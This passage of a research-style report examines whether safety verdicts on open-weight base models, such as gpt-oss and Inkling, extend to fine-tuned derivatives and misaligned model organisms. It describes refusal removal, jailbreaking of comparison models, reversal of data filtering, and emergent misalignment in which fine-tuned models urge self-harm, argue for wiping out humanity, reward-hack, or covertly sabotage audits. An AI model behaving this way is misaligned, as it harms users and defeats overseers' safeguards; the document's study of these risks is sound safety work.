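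Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but even the 3-billion-weight model needed no more than about $80 of computing. Fine-tuning also made that model slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

One team found filtering durable and the other found it fragile, but their results conflict less when expressed in the same units. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning run took about 13 exaFLOPs (13 billion billion operations). Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost about $50 today.

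| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Text, 6.9 billion weights | Proteins, 3 billion weights |
| Fine-tuning data | 305 million tokens, 0.06% of pretraining | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, 0.4% of pretraining |
| Computation | About 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Outcome | Gap survived | Performance restored |

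Maiwald and colleagues treat $50 as the cost of reversing the filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that their language models withstood that $50 attack, so full recovery could cost more.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the data. The protein models were fine-tuned on the sequences the filter had removed, then tested on other proteins of the same kinds. Related proteins share patterns, so training on some of them helps with the rest. The language models were trained on about 24,000 documents, twice each, then tested on separate facts, many of which may not have been in those documents. The protein models also had less to recover, because even the unfiltered versions were fairly poor at viral proteins by the standards of the field. Neither team tested these explanations.

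Access to data also differs. Most protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left the cost of finding them out of their $80 estimate. They warn that this may not hold for other subjects. Much practical weapons expertise has never been published, so the estimate is a poor guide to what it would cost to teach that expertise to a language model. The team also trained each model only once, and their tests measure prediction on viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm.

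One of their smaller findings bears more directly on derivatives. They fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had always allowed. Its agreement with measurements of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, making up 63 percent of its original shortfall against the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, it made up 33 percent. Training on a permitted subject had improved a skill that the withheld subject also needs. The unfiltered model improved with the same training, so a gap remained. But a capability threshold is a fixed score, so the verdict depends on the filtered model's own score, which rose.

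Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers also rely on data filtering for other open biological models, including the DNA model Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues note that earlier researchers improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded viral genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored.

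### What a verdict on the base can bound

A derivative can also gain knowledge from a model other than its base. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, solved more mathematics problems than its base, however many tries each was given. Researchers found in 2026 that fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can transfer part of that model's harmful capability. Makers who use a frontier model to write an organism's training conversations therefore need to know what subjects those conversations cover.

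A verdict on a base model therefore cannot cover every model that could be fine-tuned from it, only those produced by training of a stated kind and size. For example, testers might conclude that the model stays below the biology threshold after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, provided that the training includes no specialist biology, no answers on the subject from a stronger model, and no reward for success at biological tasks. They can check such a claim by training some models within those limits, though the best score they find is still only a lower bound on what such training could achieve.

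An organism trained on 10 million tokens of everyday conversation to flatter people would fall within those limits. An organism trained on 10 million tokens of a frontier model's flattering answers to virologists would fall outside them, even though both runs use the same amount of computation.

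## Tests that fine-tune a model for harm before its weights are released

OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained to be as dangerous as the researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The study is the fullest published attempt to measure V(B), the highest score that any derivative within a budget B can reach.

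Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated a model's potential for harm by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. This method is flawed because an attacker can change the model before using it.

The model comes in two sizes, with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The team fine-tuned the larger one, so "gpt-oss" here refers to that model unless the smaller is named.

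### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which is better than what all but a few real attackers would have.

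The attacker's budget is large even compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could therefore buy about a quarter of that computing time, and one with $5 million could buy all of it. At the upper end of the range, only a lack of expertise would stop the attacker from training a model from scratch.

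Training an organism takes far less compute. The fine-tune in the earlier example used 10 million tokens. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, so at six operations per weight per token, the run needs about 3 × 10^17 operations. One H100 could do that in under an hour at ordinary efficiency, for a few dollars.

The seven-figure budget is what the study assumes an attacker could spend, and the study does not report what its own runs cost. When outside reviewers asked about costs, OpenAI clarified its assumptions and left the estimates for later. Readers therefore know the largest attacker budget the assessment was meant to cover, but not how close the team's runs came to it.

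The team used one kind of training only to remove the model's refusals and another to try to raise its ability in biology or cybersecurity. The biology run started from a nearly finished gpt-oss that still refused, and removed the refusals along the way. The team did no special training for AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was far from the High threshold there and had already practiced many software and research tasks in its ordinary training. Instead of training it further, they tested the released version and a refusal-free version on such tasks. The self-improvement verdict is therefore based on a helpful-only test, not on training for the dangerous ability as in the other two areas.

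### Where the biology gains came from

After fine-tuning to remove its refusals, the model refused close to 0 percent of unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general science questions.

This affected only one of the four main biology tests. The other three use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, and the model already answered those before the fine-tuning. The fourth asks for long written answers about biological threats. The released model refused every question and so scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts.

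| Biology test | Expert scores | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: correct a published procedure, written answer | 42% (median); 54% (a stricter baseline) | Below both |
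| TroubleshootingBench: correct an unpublished procedure, written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The score rises from zero to above expert level mostly because the fine-tuned model refuses less often. The expert baseline is also low, and OpenAI describes it as approximate.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser to raise its ability in biology. They attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests. By their account, then, the specialist data added little, though it was the part of the training most likely to teach the model something new. The model still fell short of the experts, even though the team had built exercises in debugging laboratory procedures, its weakest skill in early experiments.

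Question format also seems to matter. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 percent on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, but none reached the expert level on the two tests where models had to find and fix the fault in their own words. Those two tests are closer to real laboratory work and are probably the better guide.

Browsing doesn't fit neatly into the three ways a derivative can outscore its base. It adds no facts to the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models that a model can use facts it never learned. The makers of a model organism should therefore compare it with a base model that has the same tools.

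The team also had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, but this produced no further gains.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether gpt-oss was missing biology knowledge that an attacker could put back. Before training the model, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. They removed the refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by quickly training it on more biology.

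O'Brien remarked in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that this result was hard to reconcile with the evidence that filtering works. One possible explanation is that halving the number of relevant documents is a weak intervention. A fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien's team, by contrast, tried to remove all the relevant documents. If this explanation is right, the gpt-oss result is weak evidence about a model whose developer filtered strictly, and such a model might improve more if someone trained it on the removed material.

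### Why the cybersecurity training added little

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, the closed model it used for comparison.

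A harder test put the model in five simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where it had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack. No version of gpt-oss completed any of them unaided, and neither did o3. Wallace and colleagues' paper implies that models had some success when testers gave hints, while the model card, also from OpenAI, reports none. The paper's results come from a near-final version of the model and the card's from the released one, which may explain the difference.

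Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had helped in biology but did little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent.

The model's main weakness was poor general work habits. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a little more training on security puzzles did not fix these problems, because the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

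They tried three other methods as well:

- They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3.
- They had it propose several next steps each time and choose the best.
- They let it retry whole challenges.

None of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. The first is especially informative for derivatives because it involved learning from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a stronger model's worked solutions could extend the range of math problems a model solved, but the precursor's solutions produced no comparable gain here.

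To estimate how far retrying could go, the team fitted a curve to the success rates:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries, with a number α added to allow for a model repeating its own mistakes. The tries are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred tries give the same chance of success as ten independent ones. With a success rate of 10 percent per try, a model would need 14 independent tries for a 75 percent chance of success, but about 173 if α were 0.5. According to the curve, gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75 percent on the professional challenges.

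An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can make 367 tries, but probably couldn't make that many on somebody else's network without being noticed.

That distinction reveals a weakness in how the team measured the effect of training. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of its tries at a challenge has a 93 percent chance of solving it by this measure. If training raised its success rate to 60 percent, that chance would rise by only 7 points, even though the model would succeed three times as often. As in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the training could have made gpt-oss more reliable, which is what an attacker on a live network needs, without changing the reported score much.

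The cyber range scores were zero both before and after training, so they can't show whether the training brought gpt-oss any closer to succeeding. They also don't rule out a small chance of success. OpenAI ran each test 30 times, and a model with a 5 percent chance of success would fail all 30 about one time in five. Still, failing all five scenarios unaided is good evidence that gpt-oss was far from carrying out attacks on its own, since Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve every one.

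### A model in place of a threshold

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The easiest part of the argument to check from outside is a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High:

fine-tuned gpt-oss < o3 < High.

In cybersecurity, the argument is fairly comfortable. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and OpenAI considered o3 itself to be well below High.

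The headroom is smaller in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge and lower on the others. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. So gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 in biology and had roughly the same headroom. That headroom may have been small, since OpenAI had begun a month earlier to treat another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

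METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method and describes o3 as close to the High threshold. On OpenAI's earlier measurements, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test seemed to METR especially important to whether OpenAI would call it High.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of those six. OpenAI fixed an error in ProtocolQA that had inflated scores, trained the model on exercises more like that test, plotted the effect of extra computation, explained its assumptions about the attacker, and reported more clearly which failures were refusals. Several of these changes made the search for dangerous abilities more thorough, so the review evidently improved the experiment. OpenAI reported adopting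 nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight.

OpenAI only partly addressed the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it decides this through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

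In the notation used here, OpenAI published E, the best score its testers found, but not T, and this is a serious gap. On the test of hands-on knowledge, for example, every model beat the 63 percent baseline and none beat the 80 percent one, so if one of these baselines is the criterion, whether the models met it depends on which one it is. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model fell short of experts at debugging procedures. But they can't work out how far it fell short of High, which anyone relying on the verdict for a derivative needs to know.

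The review was also narrow in scope. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the decision to release the weights. METR first saw results from applying the method to o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments later. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says this approval changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

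### What the search left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several ways their search could have fallen short. Their training sets were small and patchy. The security challenges, for example, covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with basic tools, although other researchers had improved performance by dividing a task among several cooperating agents. The team also did no further pretraining, so they did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They consider this a real gap because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

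OpenAI also declined one reviewer's suggestion to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test. It had tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from it in the others.

These omissions all make E lower than V(B). The quality of OpenAI's training software raises E, since a typical attacker would get worse results from the same data. E probably overestimates what someone with OpenAI's data and weaker software could achieve, but it could be far below what a state laboratory with unpublished expertise could achieve.

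The small gains also don't show that fine-tuning adds little to models in general, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a great deal of reinforcement learning before the test. A base model whose developer had done less might gain much more from the same fine-tuning.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The team assessed the absolute risk of gpt-oss by asking whether it could reach the High threshold. They also assessed its marginal risk by asking whether releasing it would give people more dangerous capability than the best model they could already download.

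Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though usually by a little. On long written answers, all the models' scores were within the margin of error of each other. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before fine-tuning. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

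The team tested gpt-oss more aggressively than the other models, which it did not fine-tune for harm or give the same tools. It also had to jailbreak the other models to get the long written answers, which can make answers worse. With equal treatment, the gap would probably have been smaller.

Developers have good reason to consider marginal risk, because withholding a model achieves very little if people have already downloaded weights that are at least as dangerous and nobody can recall them. But marginal risk depends on what other companies release. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, which the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and they were good enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The marginal risk of releasing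 gpt-oss fell within weeks, although the model was no less capable.

By the same reasoning, developers can collectively cross a threshold in small steps. Suppose the threshold is 60, the best open model scores 50, and each new release scores 3 points more than the last. The fourth release scores 62, which is over the threshold, yet every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 3 points to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

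### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, relied mainly on marginal risk when it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing for Inkling and a smaller sibling: in-house evaluations, tests by four outside organizations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. One of those organizations, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

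The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It acknowledged that matching existing models is not enough by itself. It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, since people can customize it and it accepts images and audio. OpenAI had cited gpt-oss's lack of image input as a limit on that model's usefulness in a laboratory, but this limit doesn't apply to Inkling.

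Thinking Machines Lab used "refusal-suppressed variants" of Inkling to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). These variants correspond to the version of gpt-oss from which OpenAI removed only the refusals. The card gives no scores for them on dangerous biology or cybersecurity tasks. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same tests and reports the same conclusion for the smaller model, also without such scores.

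The finding that Inkling poses no material risk beyond existing models is less useful to someone fine-tuning a misaligned model from it than OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss. It compares Inkling with other models instead of a threshold, so it is not a below-threshold verdict. The same finding would be true of a very dangerous model if similarly dangerous ones were already available. The maker of the misaligned model can cite it as evidence that Inkling is no worse than the alternatives, but would need separate evidence that those alternatives are safe.

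Thinking Machines Lab was more cautious with derivatives of its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on November 5, announced that customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers immediately but could not download the results until the weights were public. The company planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. Until then, it kept control of every derivative as well as the base model.

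### How far open models have moved since

The scores from 2025 describe a generation of models that newer ones have left well behind. The companies' own results on general tests show how quickly this happened:

| Test | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | GLM 5.2, another open model, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.1% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 14.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% |
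| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0% | 46.0% | 54.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 62.4% | 77.6% | 80.0% |

The companies used different test software, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of these are much larger.

By November 2026, the leading open model was close to the best closed ones on at least some long technical tasks. Thinking Machines Lab found that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved an average of 60.5 out of 69 problems that involved making processor code run faster, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI judged to have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Speeding up code is a different skill from breaking into computers, so this result doesn't show that Kimi would also reach Critical.

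Of the verdicts on gpt-oss, the one on cybersecurity applies least well to these newer models. Gpt-oss failed largely because it was bad at managing its time, using its tools and persisting with a task. Developers have worked hardest to improve these general skills, and the table's last row suggests that they have succeeded. Fine-tuning a newer model on security puzzles might add a great deal, because the weaknesses that hid any gain in gpt-oss may be gone.

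Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from tuning a model toward particular tasks.

### What this kind of verdict covers

A model organism fine-tuned from gpt-oss to flatter people is well covered by OpenAI's verdict in biology and cybersecurity. If its training weakens the refusals, OpenAI has already measured what the model does without them. If its training brings out a latent ability in either field, OpenAI should have found at least as much, because it searched for such abilities deliberately and with a far larger budget. A verdict based only on prompting the same model would have rested on a score of zero on the written questions about biological threats, and would have covered neither case.

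The coverage is narrower for AI self-improvement, where the verdict extends to models that have lost their refusals but not to models trained for the ability itself. The study provides no evidence about abilities outside OpenAI's three categories, such as persuasion, and an organism trained to manipulate people might well become more persuasive.

A fine-tune's purpose also doesn't reliably show whether it falls within the limits. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model in general science or ordinary security work could increase dangerous abilities as a by-product. Suppose researchers want a model organism that secretly sabotages security audits. They might train it on thousands of expert audits written by a 2026 frontier model, so that it audits well enough for the sabotage to be worth studying. OpenAI's attempt to teach gpt-oss from a stronger model failed, but the teacher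 was a precursor of o3, and a much stronger one might succeed. The researchers would have to test that organism's hacking ability directly.

OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model for harm. The smaller one is weaker on nearly every general test that OpenAI reports, so with the same training it would very probably score lower in biology and cybersecurity too. The larger model's verdict is therefore a reasonable guide for misaligned models fine-tuned from either.

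## What misalignment fine-tuning does to a model's abilities

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, then measured how much more dangerous it had become. Researchers who build misaligned model organisms usually do neither. They train a model to misbehave, count how often it does, and perhaps run a few general tests to check that it still works. Those tests provide most of the evidence on what misalignment fine-tuning does to a model's abilities.

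### A few thousand examples

Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

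According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it did so in the original results 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Costa and Vicente report in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that each dataset has 6,000 to 7,049 examples. Domingues and colleagues note that the effect appears even with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank.

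Fine-tuning a misaligned model also takes little computation. Costa and Vicente trained Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion of its weights for each token, on the insecure-code dataset. With about 6,000 examples of at most 4,096 tokens each, the run would take roughly two hours on one H100 processor at ordinary efficiency and cost about $5. The computation for a typical model organism is therefore well within the budget of the attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

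Misalignment fine-tuning doesn't always work. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion weights. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12. With both datasets, larger models tended to change more. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but none of their eight models had more than 70 billion weights, so the two results are compatible.

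### General tests before and after

Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100, separately for alignment and coherence (whether the answer made sense).

| Model | Alignment: original / secure code / insecure code | Coherence: original / secure code / insecure code |
|---|---|---|
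| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 / 93.6 / 41.9 | 99.2 / 95.5 / 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 / 95.7 / 67.7 | 99.5 / 98.4 / 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 / 82.1 / 61.0 | 98.8 / 45.6 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 / 83.5 / 53.5 | 96.7 / 76.7 / 42.5 |

The damage to coherence ranges from slight to severe. Harmful content isn't the only cause, because Qwen3 became even less coherent after training on secure code. A fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to be left out of the study because it answered most questions with code after training on either kind of code. Only 18 of the 240 answers from the version trained on insecure code could be graded.

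Yet none of the four models in the table scored detectably lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The sample had only 228 questions, so it could have missed a change of two or three points. Still, a model that rambles in conversation but keeps its test scores has probably lost very little of what it knew, and someone with the weights might make it coherent again with a little more training. Incoherence is therefore a poor reason to expect a lower V(B).

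Domingues and colleagues covered more ground with smaller models. They trained each of eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, most of them full of bad advice or wrong answers, and tested the models before and after on school science, school mathematics and following precise instructions. Some of the average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Training data | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
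|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Bad medical advice | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Bad legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Wrong mathematics | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 |
| Flattery | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.8 |

No dataset raised any of the three averages by more than 1.9 points. Training on the harmful answers lowered overall ability by an average of 1.36 points, while training on good answers to the same questions raised it by 0.14, so the bad answers caused most of the loss. Two of the eight models accounted for a large share of the loss, dropping about 6 or 7 points each. The other six changed by less than 2 points.

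A model can score lower after fine-tuning without losing ability. A model trained on thousands of wrong solutions may still be able to find the right ones but have learned not to give them, as the password-locked models did. This could explain part of the 22.6-point drop in mathematics. If so, the base model's score would be a better guide to what the fine-tuned model is able to do than the fine-tuned model's own score.

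In the same study, the refusal rate averaged over all 13 datasets fell by 6 percentage points in the most affected model and rose by 4 in another. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from training a model to comply with harmful requests, which is meant to remove refusals. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several methods of training for harmful compliance on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average scores on four general tests fell by 6 points with the most damaging method and rose by 1 with the least. They guess that scores occasionally rose because the training freed abilities that safety training had restricted.

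Training on insecure code lowered the scores of the models in the table by about 1 point on average, so neither kind of training seems to affect general ability much. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and mostly different tests.

### The test that almost nobody runs

School mathematics is very different from virology, so a fine-tune could leave every score above unchanged and still raise or lower a dangerous ability. To find out whether it did, someone would have to give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same dangerous-capability test.

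There seem to be almost no published results of this kind. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists what 11 earlier projects measured. All 11 reported how often the organism showed the intended behavior, and four reported its general knowledge. The list has no category for dangerous abilities. That omission is understandable, because the list is meant for judging whether organisms are realistic enough to test interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, but it also suggests that researchers rarely consider dangerous abilities in these models.

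The closest case is the organism that Finke and colleagues trained to withhold software flaws. They checked how well it could still describe the harder flaws, a cybersecurity skill. None of their organisms fully retained that skill, partly because the base model couldn't reliably find the hardest flaws either and partly because the grader was strict. On general tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following, their new organism stayed close to its base. This is encouraging, but the team was checking whether a hidden ability had survived, not whether any had increased, and they didn't compare the result with a capability threshold.

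Domingues and colleagues asked their models about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful answers became 16 percentage points more common in one model and less than 8 points more common in the others, the smallest shift of the eight behaviors they tracked. The graders checked whether the model complied with the request, but not whether its answer was correct. In a small sample, they also agreed only weakly with a human on this subject.

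About three-quarters of those questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with the answer options removed. Because WMDP has an answer key, anyone who has both sets of weights can run the original version before and after the training and see whether the score changed. The test would be imperfect, but it would take little work and would be better than guessing.

### Harmful answers that show no skill

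Without such measurements, an organism's alarming answers are poor evidence that it has become more capable, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless data, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. A separate model, Llama Guard, classified the responses as harmful or not.

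One of the harmless datasets consisted of school science questions with one-letter answers. Models trained on it got better at science questions, but some also began to answer the unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labeled many of those letters unsafe. The measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27 to 49 percent for the version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that did best at science, and from 7 to 36 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

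A single-letter answer can't help anybody make a weapon. The judge scored a loss of ability as a loss of safety, so the results wrongly indicated that the model had become more dangerous.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't study misaligned models, and one-letter training is an extreme case. Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually discard incoherent answers before they count the harmful ones. That helps, but it shrinks the sample. In one 8-billion-parameter model that Domingues and colleagues tested, the share of coherent answers fell by 26 percentage points on average, and the remaining answers may not be typical of the model.

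An answer can also be coherent without showing any skill. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. The second answer is much more disturbing, but any language model could have written it. Similarly, bad medical advice is harmful because it is wrong, so a model's giving more of it isn't evidence that the model has learned medicine.

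In the earlier formula S = c × a, a count of harmful answers mostly measures c, the share of requests that the model attempts. A capability threshold also depends on a, the share of attempts that are right. In the invented example, the refusing assistant attempts 24 percent of the dangerous questions and gets 42 percent of those right, for a score of 10. Suppose an organism made from it attempts 48 percent and gets 35 percent right. It gives twice as many harmful answers and scores 17, although its accuracy has fallen. Its score is still well below the helpful-only score of 42, so a verdict based on that score covers it.

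Schreiber and Goldstein provide some direct evidence that misalignment and skill develop separately. They tested their models at intervals during training, both for writing insecure code and for misbehaving in other contexts. In five of the seven runs that produced broad misalignment, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Across their runs, progress on the task was almost uncorrelated with the change in alignment.

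The count of harmful answers depends on the judge and the cutoff. In *Position*, a critique of methods in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) regraded one set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and about 6 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few percent may therefore reflect little more than training on unusual data.

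### How well the base model's verdict holds

These results support applying the base model's verdict to a typical organism fairly well. The small amount of training is not the main reason, since training even thirteen parameters can bring out an ability that a model already has.

The verdict also shouldn't depend on the drop in general scores, because the damage is often avoidable. Wang and colleagues took 80 published model organisms whose chat quality had fallen to 86 percent of the base model's. They retrained them with a different method to follow the same hidden rules, which restored much of the lost quality. They recommend this method, and also blending the finished weights partway back toward the base model's. If researchers follow this advice, future organisms will be less damaged and should also be closer to their base models, which makes the base model's verdict more likely to cover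 them.

The best argument that the base model's verdict covers the misaligned models is that six thousand examples of reckless financial advice contain no virology, so they can't teach any. Fine-tuning on them could still weaken refusals or bring out an ability the base model had but didn't show, but thorough tests of the base model should already have allowed for both.

This argument weakens as the training data gets closer to a dangerous subject, and several well-known kinds of organism are fairly close.

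Training on insecure code gives a model thousands of examples of security flaws. The base model could presumably have written most of these flaws on request, and cyber tests measure a different skill, which is finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. The training is therefore unlikely to produce a strong hacker, but the tests that Domingues and colleagues ran before and after it included no hacking, so they can't confirm this.

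Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model false content, which should lower its biology score if it has any effect. But scores on multiple-choice tests can rise anyway, as they did when O'Brien and colleagues trained on false biology documents. Developers who see a small rise on such a test after fine-tuning a misaligned model should check it with questions that require written answers before concluding that the model has learned something dangerous.

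**Work as an agent** is the most serious exception. Domingues and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found emergent misalignment after reward hacking, or cheating to earn a high score, in production reinforcement learning, which companies use to make their models more capable. An organism made this way may have gained skill along with its misalignment, and the two-hour estimate above doesn't show how much training it had. Training on long tasks is also the obvious way to improve the poor work habits that held gpt-oss back in hacking.

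If Schreiber and Goldstein are right that the effect is most consistent above 200 billion weights, researchers who want a strongly misaligned model organism have a reason to start from a large model. Larger models usually score higher on dangerous-capability tests, so they tend to sit closer to the threshold.

### What a misuse threshold leaves out

Even a correct verdict on the limits of an organism's abilities gives only part of the information needed to judge the harm it might cause. Most capability thresholds are about misuse, and are based on how much the model would help a person who wants to do harm.

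*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, tests for chemical and biological abilities that could lower the barriers to someone developing harmful agents. The tests don't measure whether the model would do harm without being asked, because an ordinary assistant is assumed not to. A misaligned model organism is deliberately trained to violate that assumption.

A simple way to express the difference is

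expected damage = opportunities × share in which the model acts harmfully × chance that the act succeeds × damage if it does.

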